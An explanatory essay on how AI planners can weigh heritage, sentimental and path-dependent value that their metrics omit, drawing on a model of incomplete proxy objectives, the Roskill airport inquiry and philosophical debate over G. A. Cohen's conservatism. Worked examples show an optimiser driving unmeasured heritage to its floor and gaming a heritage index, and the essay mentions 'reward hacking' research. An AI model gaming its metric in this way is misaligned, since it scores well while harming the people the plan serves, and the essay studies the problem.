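# How AI planners should weigh heritage, sentimental and path-dependent value that metrics omit

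## What AI planners optimise and what their metrics leave out

An AI planner is a system that chooses or recommends how to use scarce resources, such as land, public money, storage space or computing time. Its designers give it an objective, which is a formula that scores each possible plan, and constraints, which are limits that no plan may break, such as a budget or the edge of a site. The planner searches for the best-scoring plan within those limits. Much of what people want from a plan has no existing measure, so the formula usually uses proxy metrics, which are measured quantities that the planner optimises instead. For example, travel time is a proxy for how convenient a city is, and clicks are a proxy for whether a website is worth visiting.

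Value that comes from the past is hard to measure in this way. Heritage value is the value a thing has for a community or the public because of its history or cultural meaning. A street market that has filled the same square for three hundred years has heritage value that a new retail park with the same turnover lacks. Sentimental value is the value a thing has for a particular person because of its link to people, relationships or events in that person's life. A chipped mixing bowl may be worth nothing in a shop but a good deal to the daughter of the woman who used it. Both are kinds of path-dependent value, which depends on how a situation came about as well as how it is now. Path-dependent value can also exist without heritage or sentiment. It matters whether the person at the front of a queue waited two hours or pushed in, but an objective that scores only the end state gives both cases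 the same score.

Philosophers separate instrumental value, the value of a thing as a means to something else, from final value, the value it has for its own sake. Economists separate use value from non-use value. Use value comes from doing something with a thing, such as worshipping in a church or charging visitors to see it. Non-use value is the value people place on things they do not use. Its best-known part is existence value, which Holland's *The Assumptions of Cost-Benefit Analysis* explains as the value people attach to a thing's existence, whatever use they might make of it. *The Emperor's Old Clothes* (Adams, 1993) reports that a British government guide to policy appraisal added existence values to user values and option values (the worth of keeping a future use available), and gave the Grand Canyon and the Norfolk Broads as examples. A non-use value can be either instrumental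 or final. Someone who would pay to save a chapel she will never enter places a non-use value on it, but her payment alone does not show whether she cares about the chapel for its own sake or because it holds a village together.

An AI planner can mishandle heritage, sentimental and path-dependent value in two opposite ways. It can give this value zero weight, which happens by default when the objective leaves it out. Or its designers, trying to avoid this, can make it protect whatever exists when the software starts, without any reason to think the old arrangement is better than the alternatives. Arbitrary protection also harms people, such as those who would have used flats or clinics that were never built, but they are harder to identify.

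### The formulas in use

The AI planners that most people meet every day are recommender systems, which choose the videos, articles and posts that get the limited space on a screen. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) point out that these systems often optimise engagement figures computed from users' behaviour and leave out truthfulness, social cohesion and time well spent. A planner for roads or public services can do the same with journey times, construction costs or the distance to the nearest school. In *Culture in the Code*, an anthropologist's critique of AI design, Schmer-Galunder (2026) traces the habit of optimising to control theory, a branch of engineering used for problems like missile guidance. She grants that optimising works well where "better" is unambiguous, as with a shorter route or a more accurate forecast.

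AI planners can draw on many monetary values already used in public planning. *The price of everything* (Kay, 2019) describes the cost-benefit model that Britain's Department for Transport requires for major projects. The model priced an hour of a taxi passenger's time at £13.57, an hour of the driver's at £9.94 and an hour of a walking commuter's at £7.69, and it projected such values to the penny as far ahead as 2052. In the early 1990s, according to Adams, the department's package for road schemes left environmental damage out of the cash sum. An official who read the result could still use judgement to account for what the sum omitted, but a search algorithm that ranks ten thousand possible routes by the sum alone cannot, and it will favour routes through whatever has been left unpriced.

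### What happens to an omitted attribute

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modelled how much harm a robot can do when its objective is incomplete. In their model, a human can change the world only through a robot. The state of the world is a list of L attributes, and the human's true utility rises with each of them. The attributes draw on a shared resource, so beyond some point one can grow only if another shrinks. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The designer cannot write down everything the human cares about, so the robot's proxy objective depends on only J attributes, where J is smaller than L. The robot then increases the proxy's value step by step, as far as the resource constraint allows.

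If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above its floor. The robot could lower it a little and spend the shared resource this frees on an attribute in the proxy. The proxy score would rise, so the state would not be final. The argument holds even if the robot is indifferent, rather than hostile, to what it uses up, provided that the resource has another use.

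Suppose a town has 30 units of resource to divide among housing (a), transport (b) and heritage (c), and each must get at least 1. True utility is ln a + ln b + ln c, so each further unit of a good adds less than the one before. The planner's metric is ln a + ln b, because nobody found a way to measure heritage. The town starts with 8 units of housing, 8 of transport and 14 of heritage.

| Housing, transport, heritage | Planner's metric | True utility |
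|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 14 (start) | 4.16 | 6.80 |
| 10, 10, 10 | 4.61 | 6.91 |
| 11.75, 11.75, 6.5 | 4.93 | 6.80 |
| 14.5, 14.5, 1 (planner's choice) | 5.35 | 5.35 |

The metric rises throughout, from 4.16 to 5.35, but true utility rises only until heritage has fallen to 10. True utility is back at its starting level when heritage reaches about 6.5, and it ends at 5.35, well below where it started. An official who checked the project after its first few steps would have found real improvement and a metric that tracked it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same pattern in a model of a recommender system whose designers care about four things but score only two. Overall value rises, levels off and then falls, whichever two the designers pick.

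Leaving an omitted attribute at its floor is not always a mistake. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the result "may not even be suboptimal". If heritage in the example carried less than about 7 per cent of the weight of housing, the best division would leave it at 1 unit, just as the incomplete metric does. The harm depends on how much people care about the last units lost and on how low the floor is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a stronger theorem. Suppose that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, as tends to happen with diminishing returns. Then optimisation will drive true utility below any chosen level if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. In the town example, lowering the floor for heritage from 1 unit to a hundredth of a unit cuts the final utility from 5.35 to 0.81.

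German forestry illustrates the theorem, in an example Schmer-Galunder retells from the political scientist James Scott. Eighteenth-century foresters replanted woods in regular rows to maximise timber. Output and revenue rose, and the method became the world standard for a century. The plan left out undergrowth, game, resin and mushrooms, which disappeared. The soil degraded, and after several generations the forest began to die. Timber production had depended on what the plan omitted, so the loss eventually showed up in the timber. Losing heritage often has no such effect on the measured outcome, since a runway carries the same traffic whether or not a medieval church once stood on the site.

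Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose remedies that can be tried on the town example. One is to forbid the robot to change any omitted attribute. Every gain on the proxy is then a real gain, since nothing else has changed. But with heritage fixed at 14, the planner can't improve anything, because 8 and 8 is already the best split of the other 16 units. The rule prevents the collapse to 5.35 but also blocks the improvement to 6.91, which makes it a small case of arbitrary protection. The town forgoes only 0.11 of utility, against the 1.56 that the unrestrained planner loses, but only because it happened to start close to the best division. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also expect the rule to be hard to apply when the omitted attributes are many and unknown. The usual approach is to penalise side effects.

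Their other remedy is regular human intervention. At fixed intervals the human looks at the state of the world and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off. This achieves nothing against the worst possible robot, which could trade a vast loss of heritage for a trivial gain in housing before the first check. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, one that gives up omitted attributes only to raise the proxy. The human should then include in the proxy the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the extra utility from a little more of an attribute divided by the resource it uses. At the start of the example the sensitivities are 1/8 for housing, 1/8 for transport and 1/14 for heritage, so heritage is the right attribute to leave out. The sensitivities are equal at 10 units each, and once heritage falls below 10 it has the highest. Leaving heritage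 out therefore does good while the first four units of it are lost, and harm after that.

Combining the remedies works better still. If the robot may trade only the most and the least sensitive attributes at each step, and must hold everything else fixed, it converges on the true optimum. From (8, 8, 14) one such trade leads to (11, 8, 11), the next to (9.5, 9.5, 11), and so on towards 10 of each. But the human has to know at every check how much a little more heritage would matter, and heritage was left out because that is hard to measure. The method also assumes change in small steps, so it suits a town that can shift one unit of budget and wait for complaints, but not a decision to demolish a building, which can't be adjusted afterwards.

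### Putting heritage into the formula

One repair is to add the missing term, so that the planner maximises ln a + ln b + ln c, goes to 10 units of each and stops. Schmer-Galunder argues that this kind of repair fails even when designers specify a value well, because an optimiser takes the most efficient path to its target, and that path rarely preserves what the value was about. She cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. She adds that many values have a right amount and no maximum. Courage, for instance, involves the right amount of risk-taking, so a planner that maximised risk-taking would overshoot it. A civilisation that optimises for one conception of flourishing also settles what flourishing is before people have finished working it out.

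Schmer-Galunder's point about overshooting applies to formulas that reward a single quantity without limit, such as a target to maximise visitor numbers at a monument. It does not apply to the town's planner, because a formula with trade-offs can set a right amount. That planner maximises a total, and diminishing returns make it stop at 10 units of heritage, fewer than it began with.

Goodhart's law is harder to escape, because c has to be replaced by something a computer can count. Suppose the town builds a heritage index that rises twice as much for a unit spent on display (floodlights, signs, a visitor centre) as for a unit spent on upkeep, although only upkeep preserves anything. A planner maximising the formula with this index will cut upkeep to its floor of 1, put about 9.3 units into display and split the rest between housing and transport. The recorded score rises from 6.80 to 7.55.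 True utility falls to 4.57, below the 5.35 the town got when the formula ignored heritage, because the display money bought nothing that anyone valued. This example does not prove Schmer-Galunder's full claim, because the value in it is badly specified. The distortion would vanish if the index matched true heritage exactly, but a designer can seldom tell from the score whether it does. AI researchers study the same problem under the name "reward hacking", where a system scores well in a way its designers never intended. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reviews that research together with the work on Goodhart's law, and compares the problem to that of an employer who writes incentives for staff whose actions are hard to observe.

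The worry about closed questions doesn't apply to the example as it stands, because the weights in the formula never change. It has some force if they can change. If the townspeople came to care about heritage twice as much as before, the best division would give heritage 15 and the other two 7.5 each. A planner that had already cut heritage to 10 could raise it to 15 only if the town could bring back the old buildings it had lost.

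Schmer-Galunder also doubts that one scale can measure such values. She writes that for many peoples, a territory carries obligations, memories and kinship, and no other territory can substitute for it. The formula can't represent this, because its 14 units of heritage are interchangeable and swapping one chapel for another doesn't change the score. She concludes by calling for affected communities to have more say over what their values mean, and for protecting "what resists optimization". A planner would need a further test to apply that protection, because some things resist measurement only because they have no value to measure.

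### The Roskill Commission

British officials met most of these difficulties more than fifty years ago. In May 1968 the government appointed a commission under a High Court judge, Eustace Roskill, to inquire when London would need a four-runway third airport and where it should go. The parliamentary record, Hansard (1971), shows that the commission cut about eighty sites to four, including Cublington, in the Buckinghamshire countryside, and Foulness, on the Essex coast. According to Bedfordshire Archives, a research team investigated the sites and reported partway through the inquiry, and the commission reached its own decision only after 74 further days of hearings. The commission's cost-benefit analysis, the largest anyone had attempted, put cash values on aircraft noise, travelling time and much else.

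In January 1971 the commission recommended Cublington, though one member, the planner Colin Buchanan, dissented. The commission had estimated that Foulness would cost £100 million more, a figure Lord Silkin challenged in the House of Lords (Hansard, 1971). He said that the whole scheme would cost about £5,400 million, that longer journeys accounted for some £71 million of the difference, and that the report allowed a margin of error of about £50 million. He also complained that the commission had put no figure on the loss of a countryside "developed over the centuries".

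The village of Stewkley would also have lost its Norman church to the runways at Cublington, and the church became the most famous item in the affair. Adams writes that the commission measured the loss by the building's fire-insurance value, £50,000, and Kay says much the same. But Boyle (2015), in *Heathrow*, writes that someone on the team proposed the insurance value, which he gives as £51,000, as a joke, everyone laughed, and the story got into the newspapers. None of the three quotes a commission document in support.

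In its conclusions, the commission seems to have weighed the church by judgement rather than by price. The extracts printed in Action Forum's *Diary of Third London Airport at Foulness* (1971) call the damage to the Vale of Aylesbury and the loss of the church "harsh sacrifices even though the latter could be moved", but the majority could not accept that these outweighed Cublington's advantages. Anthony Crosland, the minister who had set up the commission, told the Commons it was "wholly untrue" that its members had ignored the non-economic arguments. A speaker in the Lords said that many of the factors were not quantifiable, "as the Commission, after a rather shaky start, came to appreciate" (Lords Hansard, 1971). That remark would fit an early attempt at pricing which the commission later dropped, but it is only weak evidence of one. It remains unsettled whether the commission ever used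 the £50,000 figure in a working calculation.

A planner that entered the church at its insurance value of £50,000 would have produced the same ranking as one that left it out, because the gap between the options was £100 million, two thousand times as much. The insurance value is also what an insurer would pay after a fire, which is different from what the planner needs to measure. Kay makes a similar objection to pricing the church by the cost of providing another place of worship.

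The treatment of householders rests on better evidence. Adams quotes the economist David Pearce on a questionnaire in which the inquiry asked people what they would accept to leave the area. A "significant proportion" of respondents implied that no price would be enough. Taken literally, such an answer means an infinite price, and one infinite price makes the whole sum infinite. Pearce writes that the analysts cut off the distribution "at some arbitrary level". He notes that the replies conflict with the general view that each man has his price, and that an analyst who considers them irrational must still decide how to enter them in the calculation.

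In an invented example, eight of ten households would leave for £5,000 and two would not leave for any sum. If the analyst caps the refusals at £10,000 each, the ten homes together cost £60,000. If the cap is £200,000, they cost £440,000. The households' answers are the same in both cases, so the analyst's cap can largely determine whether a site looks cheap or expensive. The method's moral basis is that the winners could compensate the losers, and Adams concludes that it loses this basis when the analyst overrules the losers about what would compensate them. He also concedes that without a cap every loser has a veto. A low cap gives deep attachment almost no weight, while a veto protects every existing house against every project, whatever the owner's reason for refusing. Contingent valuation, the survey method that asks people what they would pay or accept for a change, still has to deal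 with replies that no sum would be enough.

According to Silkin, the report suggested that displaced families receive the market value of their homes, their removal expenses and a further sum for having to leave against their will. The law at the time allowed only the first two. The third was in effect a payment for sentimental value, but the amount was left undefined.

Crosland himself criticised a constraint on the commission's choices. The terms of reference, which he had helped to write, referred to a four-runway airport, and the commission drew up its short list of sites before it studied when the need would arise. It therefore considered only sites with room for four runways, although it forecast that no third runway would be finished anywhere before 1995. Crosland thought the commission had been free to recommend a smaller airport or none, but it never compared either option with Cublington.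 An AI planner can make the same mistake. If its constraints exclude a plan, it never scores that plan, so it cannot choose it, however much weight it gives to heritage.

Edward Heath's government overruled the commission in 1971 and chose Foulness, soon renamed Maplin. Needham, in *Maplin*, describes the decision as political from the start. Heath thought the damage at an inland site would be "so outrageous" that it must outweigh a small financial advantage. A 1974 review found that London's existing runways had enough capacity until 1990, and a new government abandoned Maplin that July. The commission had forecast 56.6 million passengers at London's airports in 1980, but 40 million came. Kay still thinks Cublington was the right choice, and cites the state of Heathrow since. No four-runway third airport was ever built, and Stewkley was not demolished.

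## Why an existing thing can matter more than a better replacement

Suppose the Roskill Commission had offered Stewkley a new church, slightly more beautiful than the Norman one and just as good in every other way. A planner that maximises total value would accept the exchange. Many people would object, even if they agreed that the new church was the better building. In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends such a bias in favour of keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could take their place. He called this attitude conservatism, though he was a Marxist and remained a socialist.

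### Cohen's bias and its size

Cohen gives three grounds for the bias, and spends most of the essay on what he calls particular value. Valuing a thing in this way means valuing it as the individual thing it is, and not only for the amount of value it carries. His example is a fine statue that someone destroys to make a slightly better one. Cohen objects, in a passage quoted in Nebel's *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (2021), that this treats the old statue as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value", as if only its beauty mattered. He contrasts valuing with cherishing. A collector can decide to value a painting until a better one comes along, but she can't decide to cherish it on those terms.

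Personal value is the value a thing has for someone because of its special relation to that person, and it covers much of what people call sentimental value. Matthes (2013), in *History, Value, and Irreplaceability*, discusses Cohen's example of an eraser that Cohen had carried throughout his academic career. Cohen would have hated to lose it, even in exchange for one with the same off-round shape and dingy colour. His remaining reason for keeping existing things is that people should accept some things as given and not try to shape everything to their purposes. He imagines a man who gradually replaces his own flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes. Cohen found this ghastly, but Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, are less sure that it is.

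Particular value does not depend on age. Cohen held that there is a reason not to destroy a picture painted five minutes ago, even if its pigment would make a better one. Other reasons can outweigh this one. Matthes reports that Cohen thought a conservative could believe that a new building was the greatest ever and that it was right to build it, yet still be distraught that the old one was gone. Cohen did not say how much better a replacement has to be, and in a draft of the essay, which Harry (2007) quotes in *The Truth in Conservatism*, he told readers not to expect an answer from him.

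A planner needs a number for the bias towards existing things, and Bader's review of Cohen's book *Finding Oneself in the Other* shows how that number would enter the decision to replace something. Let v(x) be the value of an existing thing x apart from that bias, v(y) the value of its possible replacement, and Δ(x) the extra weight x gets for existing. A maximiser replaces x whenever v(y) is greater than v(x), but Cohen's conservative replaces it only when v(y) − v(x) is greater than Δ(x).

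If a market hall is worth 100 and its replacement would be worth 106, a maximiser builds the replacement, but a conservative who adds a bonus of 10 for the existing hall keeps it. If the replacement would be worth 114, both build it, though the conservative has reason to regret losing the old hall. A council that kept twenty such halls, each with a possible replacement worth 106, would give up 120 units of value. Cohen accepted this loss and called conservatism "an expensive taste". The bonus also makes the result depend on how a designer divides a plan into steps. The conservative would accept one rebuilding that raised the hall's value from 100 to 130, but would refuse the first of ten rebuildings that added 3 each, although together they would also raise it to 130.

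Bader finds a deeper problem in that the replacement also earns the bonus once it exists. If someone overrides the planner and builds the hall worth 106, it then counts for 116, against 110 for the hall it replaced. A planner that was right to refuse the change beforehand would approve of it afterwards. If the planner counts the future bonus when deciding, it compares 116 with 110 and the bias disappears. A designer who wants to keep the bias must therefore give the bonus only to things that exist regardless of what the planner chooses. Even then, the planner may not correct a mistake. If replacements worth 106 and 114 are available, it should build the better one, but if it builds the worse one by mistake, that hall then counts for 116 and the planner has no reason to replace it.

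Bader also asks whether existing bad things should carry a matching penalty. With a penalty of 5, an eyesore worth −10 counts as −15, so the planner would replace it with one worth −12, then replace that with one worth −14, and so on, each worse than the last. He concludes that adding value to a thing is the wrong way to express that it matters apart from its value. He finds it more promising to say that existing things have a status people ought to respect.

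### Existence, attitudes and the good of the thing

Nebel distinguishes three answers to why an existing thing should have a claim to be preserved. He calls Cohen's own answer existential conservatism. Cohen stated it for things with intrinsic value, meaning value that a thing has in itself, apart from its consequences. Philosophers including Christine Korsgaard have pointed out that this term conflates value that comes from a thing's internal properties with final value, which a thing has if people should value it as an end. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, uses Shelly Kagan's example of the pen that Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen's special value is extrinsic, because it comes from the pen's relation to an event, but it can still be final. Nebel makes the same point with a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, citing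 Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen. He therefore restates Cohen's principle to say that if an existing thing has final value, there is reason to preserve it, even when something of equal or greater value could replace it. Much heritage has extrinsic value like that of the pen and the dress.

Nebel agrees with Cohen that people should care about valuable things and not only about the value in them, but he doubts that a bias against replacement follows. Someone might lose one of Diana's dresses while acquiring another that is valuable for the same reason and to the same degree. Nebel does not find it obvious that the owner has more to regret than if both dresses were merely useful.

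On Samuel Scheffler's account, which Nebel calls attitudinal conservatism, a person who values a thing sees herself as having reasons to cherish and preserve it. If the thing is worth valuing, she does have those reasons. Valuing also involves attachment, and attachment requires acquaintance. Nobody can be acquainted with a building that does not exist yet, so the reasons favour the old building over its replacement.

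Nebel himself proposes object-affecting conservatism. He says that things worth caring about for their own sakes, most clearly people, have status-value. We have reason to want things to go well for them, and so to preserve them when preservation is good for them. Many philosophers accept that coming into existence cannot be better for a person than never existing. If the same is true of other things with status-value, the preference for existing things follows. Grinding up a sculpture is bad for that sculpture, and making a replacement does nothing to make up for it, because no sculpture would have been worse off if the replacement had never been carved.

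Nebel tests the three positions on things that nobody thinks worth keeping for ever, such as a sandcastle or a chalk drawing on a pavement. These can have final value, so existential conservatism implies a reason to preserve them for as long as possible. Cohen's answer for bonfires and shooting stars was that it is in their nature to disappear. Attitudinal conservatism can explain why that matters, because people who value a pavement drawing value it partly as something that will soon be gone. On the object-affecting view, it is bad for the drawing if someone scrubs it out before the artist meant it to fade, but the drawing may not benefit from lasting indefinitely.

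Sensory pleasure is a similar problem for Cohen's position. A pleasant sensation is good as an end, yet nobody has reason to keep it when a slightly better one is available. Scheffler can say that people are not attached to individual sensations. Nebel can say that a pleasure matters for the sake of the person who feels it and has no status-value of its own.

Nebel's hardest cases are about restoring what someone has already replaced. The second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* is lost. Nebel imagines that scholars find a fake by the medieval philosopher Averroes, and that destroying it would somehow bring back the original. Existential conservatism favours keeping the fake, because only the fake exists. Nebel also imagines All Souls, Cohen's Oxford college, admitting undergraduates, hosting kindergarten birthday parties and becoming a Christian rock label. If its fellows could reverse all this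 just afterwards, existential conservatism would still give them a reason to keep the record label, provided it had some final value.

Attitudinal conservatism seems to do better here, since people who loved the old college have had no time to grow attached to the new one. But if attachment requires acquaintance with something that exists, nobody can now be attached to the old college either. If a memory of it is enough, a vivid idea of a future college might also be enough, which would threaten the preference for the past over the merely possible. Nebel thinks his own view supports restoration in both cases, because the originals are more worth caring about than their replacements. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, objects that this makes the cases too easy, since any theory would restore the original if it were better. When the replacement is just as good, the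 object-affecting view seems to favour the replacement, because destruction would now harm it and not the original.

Attitudinal conservatism is weakest on things that nobody values yet. No one can be attached to a wilderness that no human has visited, or to a great painting that everyone has overlooked. Nebel thinks there is still reason to preserve such things, and his view allows for this because it doesn't require anyone to value them. It does require ecosystems and paintings to have a good of their own, and he leaves open whether they do. Quigley replies that Cohen was explaining an everyday disposition, which has little to do with remote planets, and that if a wilderness has moral status, we could simply say it has rights. That may be a fair reading of Cohen, but the gap is serious for a planner of land or archives, who will often have to decide about sites that no one has surveyed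 and boxes that no one has opened.

### What history adds

In most of Cohen's examples the existing thing also has a past, and Pugh and colleagues try to separate the value of its history from the value of its existence. They imagine that Michelangelo could have destroyed his David and used its rare material to make an even better sculpture of Eve. On Cohen's view he should not. In a second case, Michelangelo makes Eve without touching David, then immediately thinks of a still better sculpture that would require destroying Eve. Replacement now seems much easier to accept. Eve exists and is by assumption more beautiful than David, but it lacks David's generations of admirers. If this intuition is right, the case for protecting David rests mostly on its history and only slightly on its existence.

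Matthes reaches a similar conclusion by asking what makes a thing irreplaceable. If a child steals a bouquet that someone has just picked from a field of equally beautiful flowers, another handful will do just as well. Cohen's theory wrongly implies that each flower is irreplaceable, because each is a distinct thing with intrinsic value. The theory also doesn't explain why merely useful things, such as umbrellas, are replaceable. Umbrellas are as distinct from one another as statues are, and Matthes suspects that Cohen left useful things out only because they are obviously replaceable.

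Matthes defines an object as meaningfully irreplaceable if and only if every candidate substitute would fail to be valuable in the same way. A unique history is not enough, since everything has one. Matthes describes a man who treats every object he has ever handled as a relic, and says the man mistakes differences between objects for differences in value. Heirlooms that matter because they belonged to a great-grandmother may all be valuable in the same way. Someone who wants a guitar that Jimi Hendrix played can accept one of his guitars in place of another, while someone who wants the guitar he played at Woodstock may have only one to choose from. So a thing can have historical value without being irreplaceable. The last umbrella on earth, by contrast, would be irreplaceable but valuable only as a tool.

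Matthes thinks people value such things for a connection with the past that they can't get in any other way. Nobody today can watch Jefferson draft the Declaration of Independence, but his desk was there. The past also has to be significant, so a piece of lint that survived the Great Fire of London does not qualify. Matthes suggests that this view could change which species conservationists save. If species A has a long evolutionary branch to itself, and B, C, D and E are close relatives of one another and of several more species, then saving A alone might preserve more distinct history than saving the other four, even though a planner that counted species would choose the four.

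Bradford (2024), in *Irreplaceable Value*, defines value as irreplaceable when it rests on properties that nothing new can acquire, such as being made by Antonio Stradivari, a property many existing violins share. A worn penny's value is replaceable because it does not rest on the penny's history, even though nothing can repeat that history. If a museum store holds forty near-identical Roman coins, all forty are irreplaceable by Bradford's definition, but none is by Matthes's, because each can stand in for the others. Both definitions are useful to a planner. Giving away one coin loses almost nothing, but a planner that reasoned this way forty times would use up a stock that no one can renew.

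### Counting history in the total

If history can give a thing final value, a maximiser has a simple reply to Cohen, which Sass sets out before answering it. The maximiser adds the old building's historical and aesthetic value to its practical benefits, does the same for the replacement, and chooses the one with the higher total. The old traditions of All Souls may have final value and may also be good for morale, in which case modernising the college would lower the total. Many of Cohen's examples would then not involve refusing something better. The reply also gives a planner a usable rule, on which history has some value but not unlimited value. Cohen's defender can stipulate that the new building is worth more even when the old one's history is counted. The maximiser can answer that people who still want to keep the old building don't believe the stipulation.

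Sass thinks this leaves something unexplained. He compares deciding whether to replace an existing cathedral with a theme park and deciding whether to build a cathedral or the same theme park on an empty site. To make the comparison fair, he supposes that planning rules delay the park until the new cathedral would have become as historically significant as the old one. It can still seem right to keep the existing cathedral but build the park on the empty site. Sass gives illustrative weights for this pattern, which fit the case as follows.

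| | Reason to preserve it if it exists | Reason to create it if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Cathedral | 98 | 90 |
| Theme park | 95 | 95 |

If the cathedral already stands, the reason to preserve it (98) is stronger than the reason to build the park (95), so the planner should keep it. On an empty site, the reason to build the park (95) is stronger than the reason to build the cathedral (90), so the planner should build the park. The park is worth 5 more than the cathedral if a thing's value equals the strength of the reason to create it, and 1 more if its value equals the average strength of the reasons to create and preserve it. Either way, there is stronger reason to preserve the cathedral even though it is less valuable. A planner that gives each finished site a single score cannot make both choices. It will build a cathedral on the empty site if it scores the cathedral higher, and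 demolish the existing cathedral if it scores the park higher.

A maximiser could say that existence itself adds value, but Sass points out that a cinema seems to gain no value from having already existed. He also considers treating a community's heritage as something separate with its own value. That would raise the total for the old cathedral, but he doubts it would explain why preserving heritage matters more than producing things that will become heritage later.

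Regret shows a similar difference. It would be odd for an executive to grieve when her company replaces a productive office with a slightly better one, but nobody should reproach a painter for weeping over a good painting she covered to make a great one. Sass explains this by saying that people owe respect to a cultural heritage and mainly show it by looking after what already connects them with it. A town that demolishes a small war memorial to make room for a more important one may be right to do so, but it still has something to regret because it has failed to meet a real demand.

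The argument rests on intuitions about invented cases, and Sass admits that such intuitions can conflict or be false. He also admits that he has no test as simple as the maximiser's for deciding when to preserve something. He thinks a much-needed hospital should usually take precedence over a historic building, and that local communities are often better placed than philosophers to decide.

### The bias without the history

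O'Brien (2021), in *Conservatism Reconsidered*, argues that judgements about Cohen's own cases do not favour his thesis over ordinary theories of value. The David example suggests one reason, since someone who wants to save David may be counting its history, or the people who love it, without thinking that existing things deserve a bonus. O'Brien therefore offers a case called Mirrored Histories, which Quigley describes in simplified form. Time has no beginning and no end. In the first history, a valuable object has always existed, and at a certain moment it ceases to exist. In the second, the same object comes into existence at that moment and lasts for ever. The object exists for equally long in both, and the person choosing would live alongside it for a whole lifetime in either. Only the first history contains a destruction, so anyone who prefers the second has a judgement that supports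 Cohen.

O'Brien thinks that people who share Cohen's attitude will have this preference. Quigley accepts that the case isolates the idea, but doubts that the idea explains much. Cohen claimed that every sane person is conservative to some degree, yet a person who saw no difference between the two histories would not seem insane. So if a planner gives weight to bare existence, this case supports only a small weight. More of the protection people want for old things has to be justified by the things' history or by people's attachments to them.

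Quigley's own account, which he calls "somewhat deflationary", rests on attachment alone. People grow attached to familiar things, including things of no particular value, such as Cohen's eraser. Breaking an attachment harms them, and the harm counts. If demolishing the market hall, worth 100, would do 10 units of harm to people attached to it, a replacement worth 106 is not worth building. Cohen reaches the same answer, but on Quigley's account the 10 measures harm to people. It falls to zero if nobody is attached to the hall, and a maximiser can include it in the total without changing anything else.

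Familiarity comes in degrees and remains after the familiar thing is gone, so on Quigley's account the reason to restore a lost building is strong at first and then fades. He accepts that the same reasoning can favour things that have never existed. If someone has spent years designing a dream home, it is better to build it for them than to give them a very different house that is slightly more valuable.

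This account needs a reason not to train people out of their attachments, and Quigley finds one in Cohen's idea of accepting the given. People who are always ready to trade what they have for something better are likely to be less happy, even if most of the trades succeed. Quigley suggests that a conservative might treat a familiar thing as 1.2 times as valuable as it is, and that a factor of 3 would be indefensible. Neither figure is a measurement, but with a factor of 1.2, the hall, valued at 100, would stand until someone proposed a replacement worth more than 120.

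### What a planner would have to record

These accounts often all support keeping a building, but they require different data. For the market hall, the records would be as follows.

| Account | What to record | When its reason to keep the hall lapses or loses |
|---|---|---|
| Existential | The hall's final value, whether it exists whatever the planner does, and the size of the bonus | The replacement's lead exceeds the bonus |
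| Attitudinal | Who values the hall, and whether it is worth valuing | Nobody values it any longer |
| Object-affecting | What is good for the hall, such as sound walls and continued use as a market | Lasting longer would do it no good |
| Historical connection | Which significant past it connects people with, and what else does so | Other surviving halls offer the same connection |
| Attachment | How familiar people are with it, and how much its loss would hurt them | The gain from replacing it exceeds the harm |

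History is the easiest of these to record, because the facts about who built the hall and what happened there do not change, although their significance can. Attitudes change, so a planner would need to ask people about them again from time to time, and no record of them can cover things nobody has yet come across. No existing dataset settles what is good for a hall, which is a matter of judgement.

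What the planner records about a thing matters most when a plan keeps only part of it. Turning the hall into flats behind its old front wall would preserve much of the hall's connection with the past. The conversion might be bad for the hall as a market, and its effect on people's attachments would depend on whether they cared about the building or the stalls. If Sass is right about the cathedral, the planner also has to record whether each thing already exists or is only proposed, because two sites that would end up identical can call for different decisions.

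## Sentimental value and whose attachments count

Strangers can see why someone would want to keep a cathedral or an old market hall, but a chipped mixing bowl may matter to one daughter and to nobody else. In *Sentimental Value*, Fletcher (2009) argues that a thing has sentimental value if and only if it is valuable for its own sake because of certain connections to people or events, as opposed to what it is like in itself. It may have belonged to a person or an animal, or someone may have given, received or used it, within a relationship of family, friendship or romantic love. Or someone may have used or acquired it during a significant experience. Fletcher admits that the definition doesn't explain why such connections create value in some cases and not in others.

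Sentimental value has to begin with emotion. Fletcher thinks it would make no sense to treasure an object because a mere business contact had used it. But the value can outlast the emotion. A place two former lovers used to visit can keep its sentimental value even if they now dislike each other or feel nothing for each other. A planner that measured only people's present feelings would miss such cases.

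### Valuable for its own sake, but not in itself

The philosopher G. E. Moore held that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on what the thing is like in itself, so it is the same at all times and in all places. He contrasted intrinsic value only with instrumental value. On that view, a ring from a loved one can be worth more than an identical ring found in the street only as a means to something else. Korsgaard distinguished intrinsic value from final value, which is the value a thing has as an end. With that distinction, the ring, like Lincoln's pen, can have final value because of its history.

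Anthony Hatzimoysis (2003) agreed that people value such things for their own sake but objected to calling this value "final". He argued that sentimental value is neither the end point of any activity nor an ultimate ingredient of well-being, and proposed the term "complete value" instead. He also worried about Korsgaard's examples of final value, which include enamelled frying pans that people value for their own sake on condition that they are useful. That condition would exclude a broken comb or a sea pebble, which has no use. Fletcher (2008), in *On Hatzimoysis on Sentimental Value*, replies that "final" here means only the opposite of instrumental. Usefulness was Korsgaard's example of an external fact that can support final value, and having belonged to a particular person can be another.

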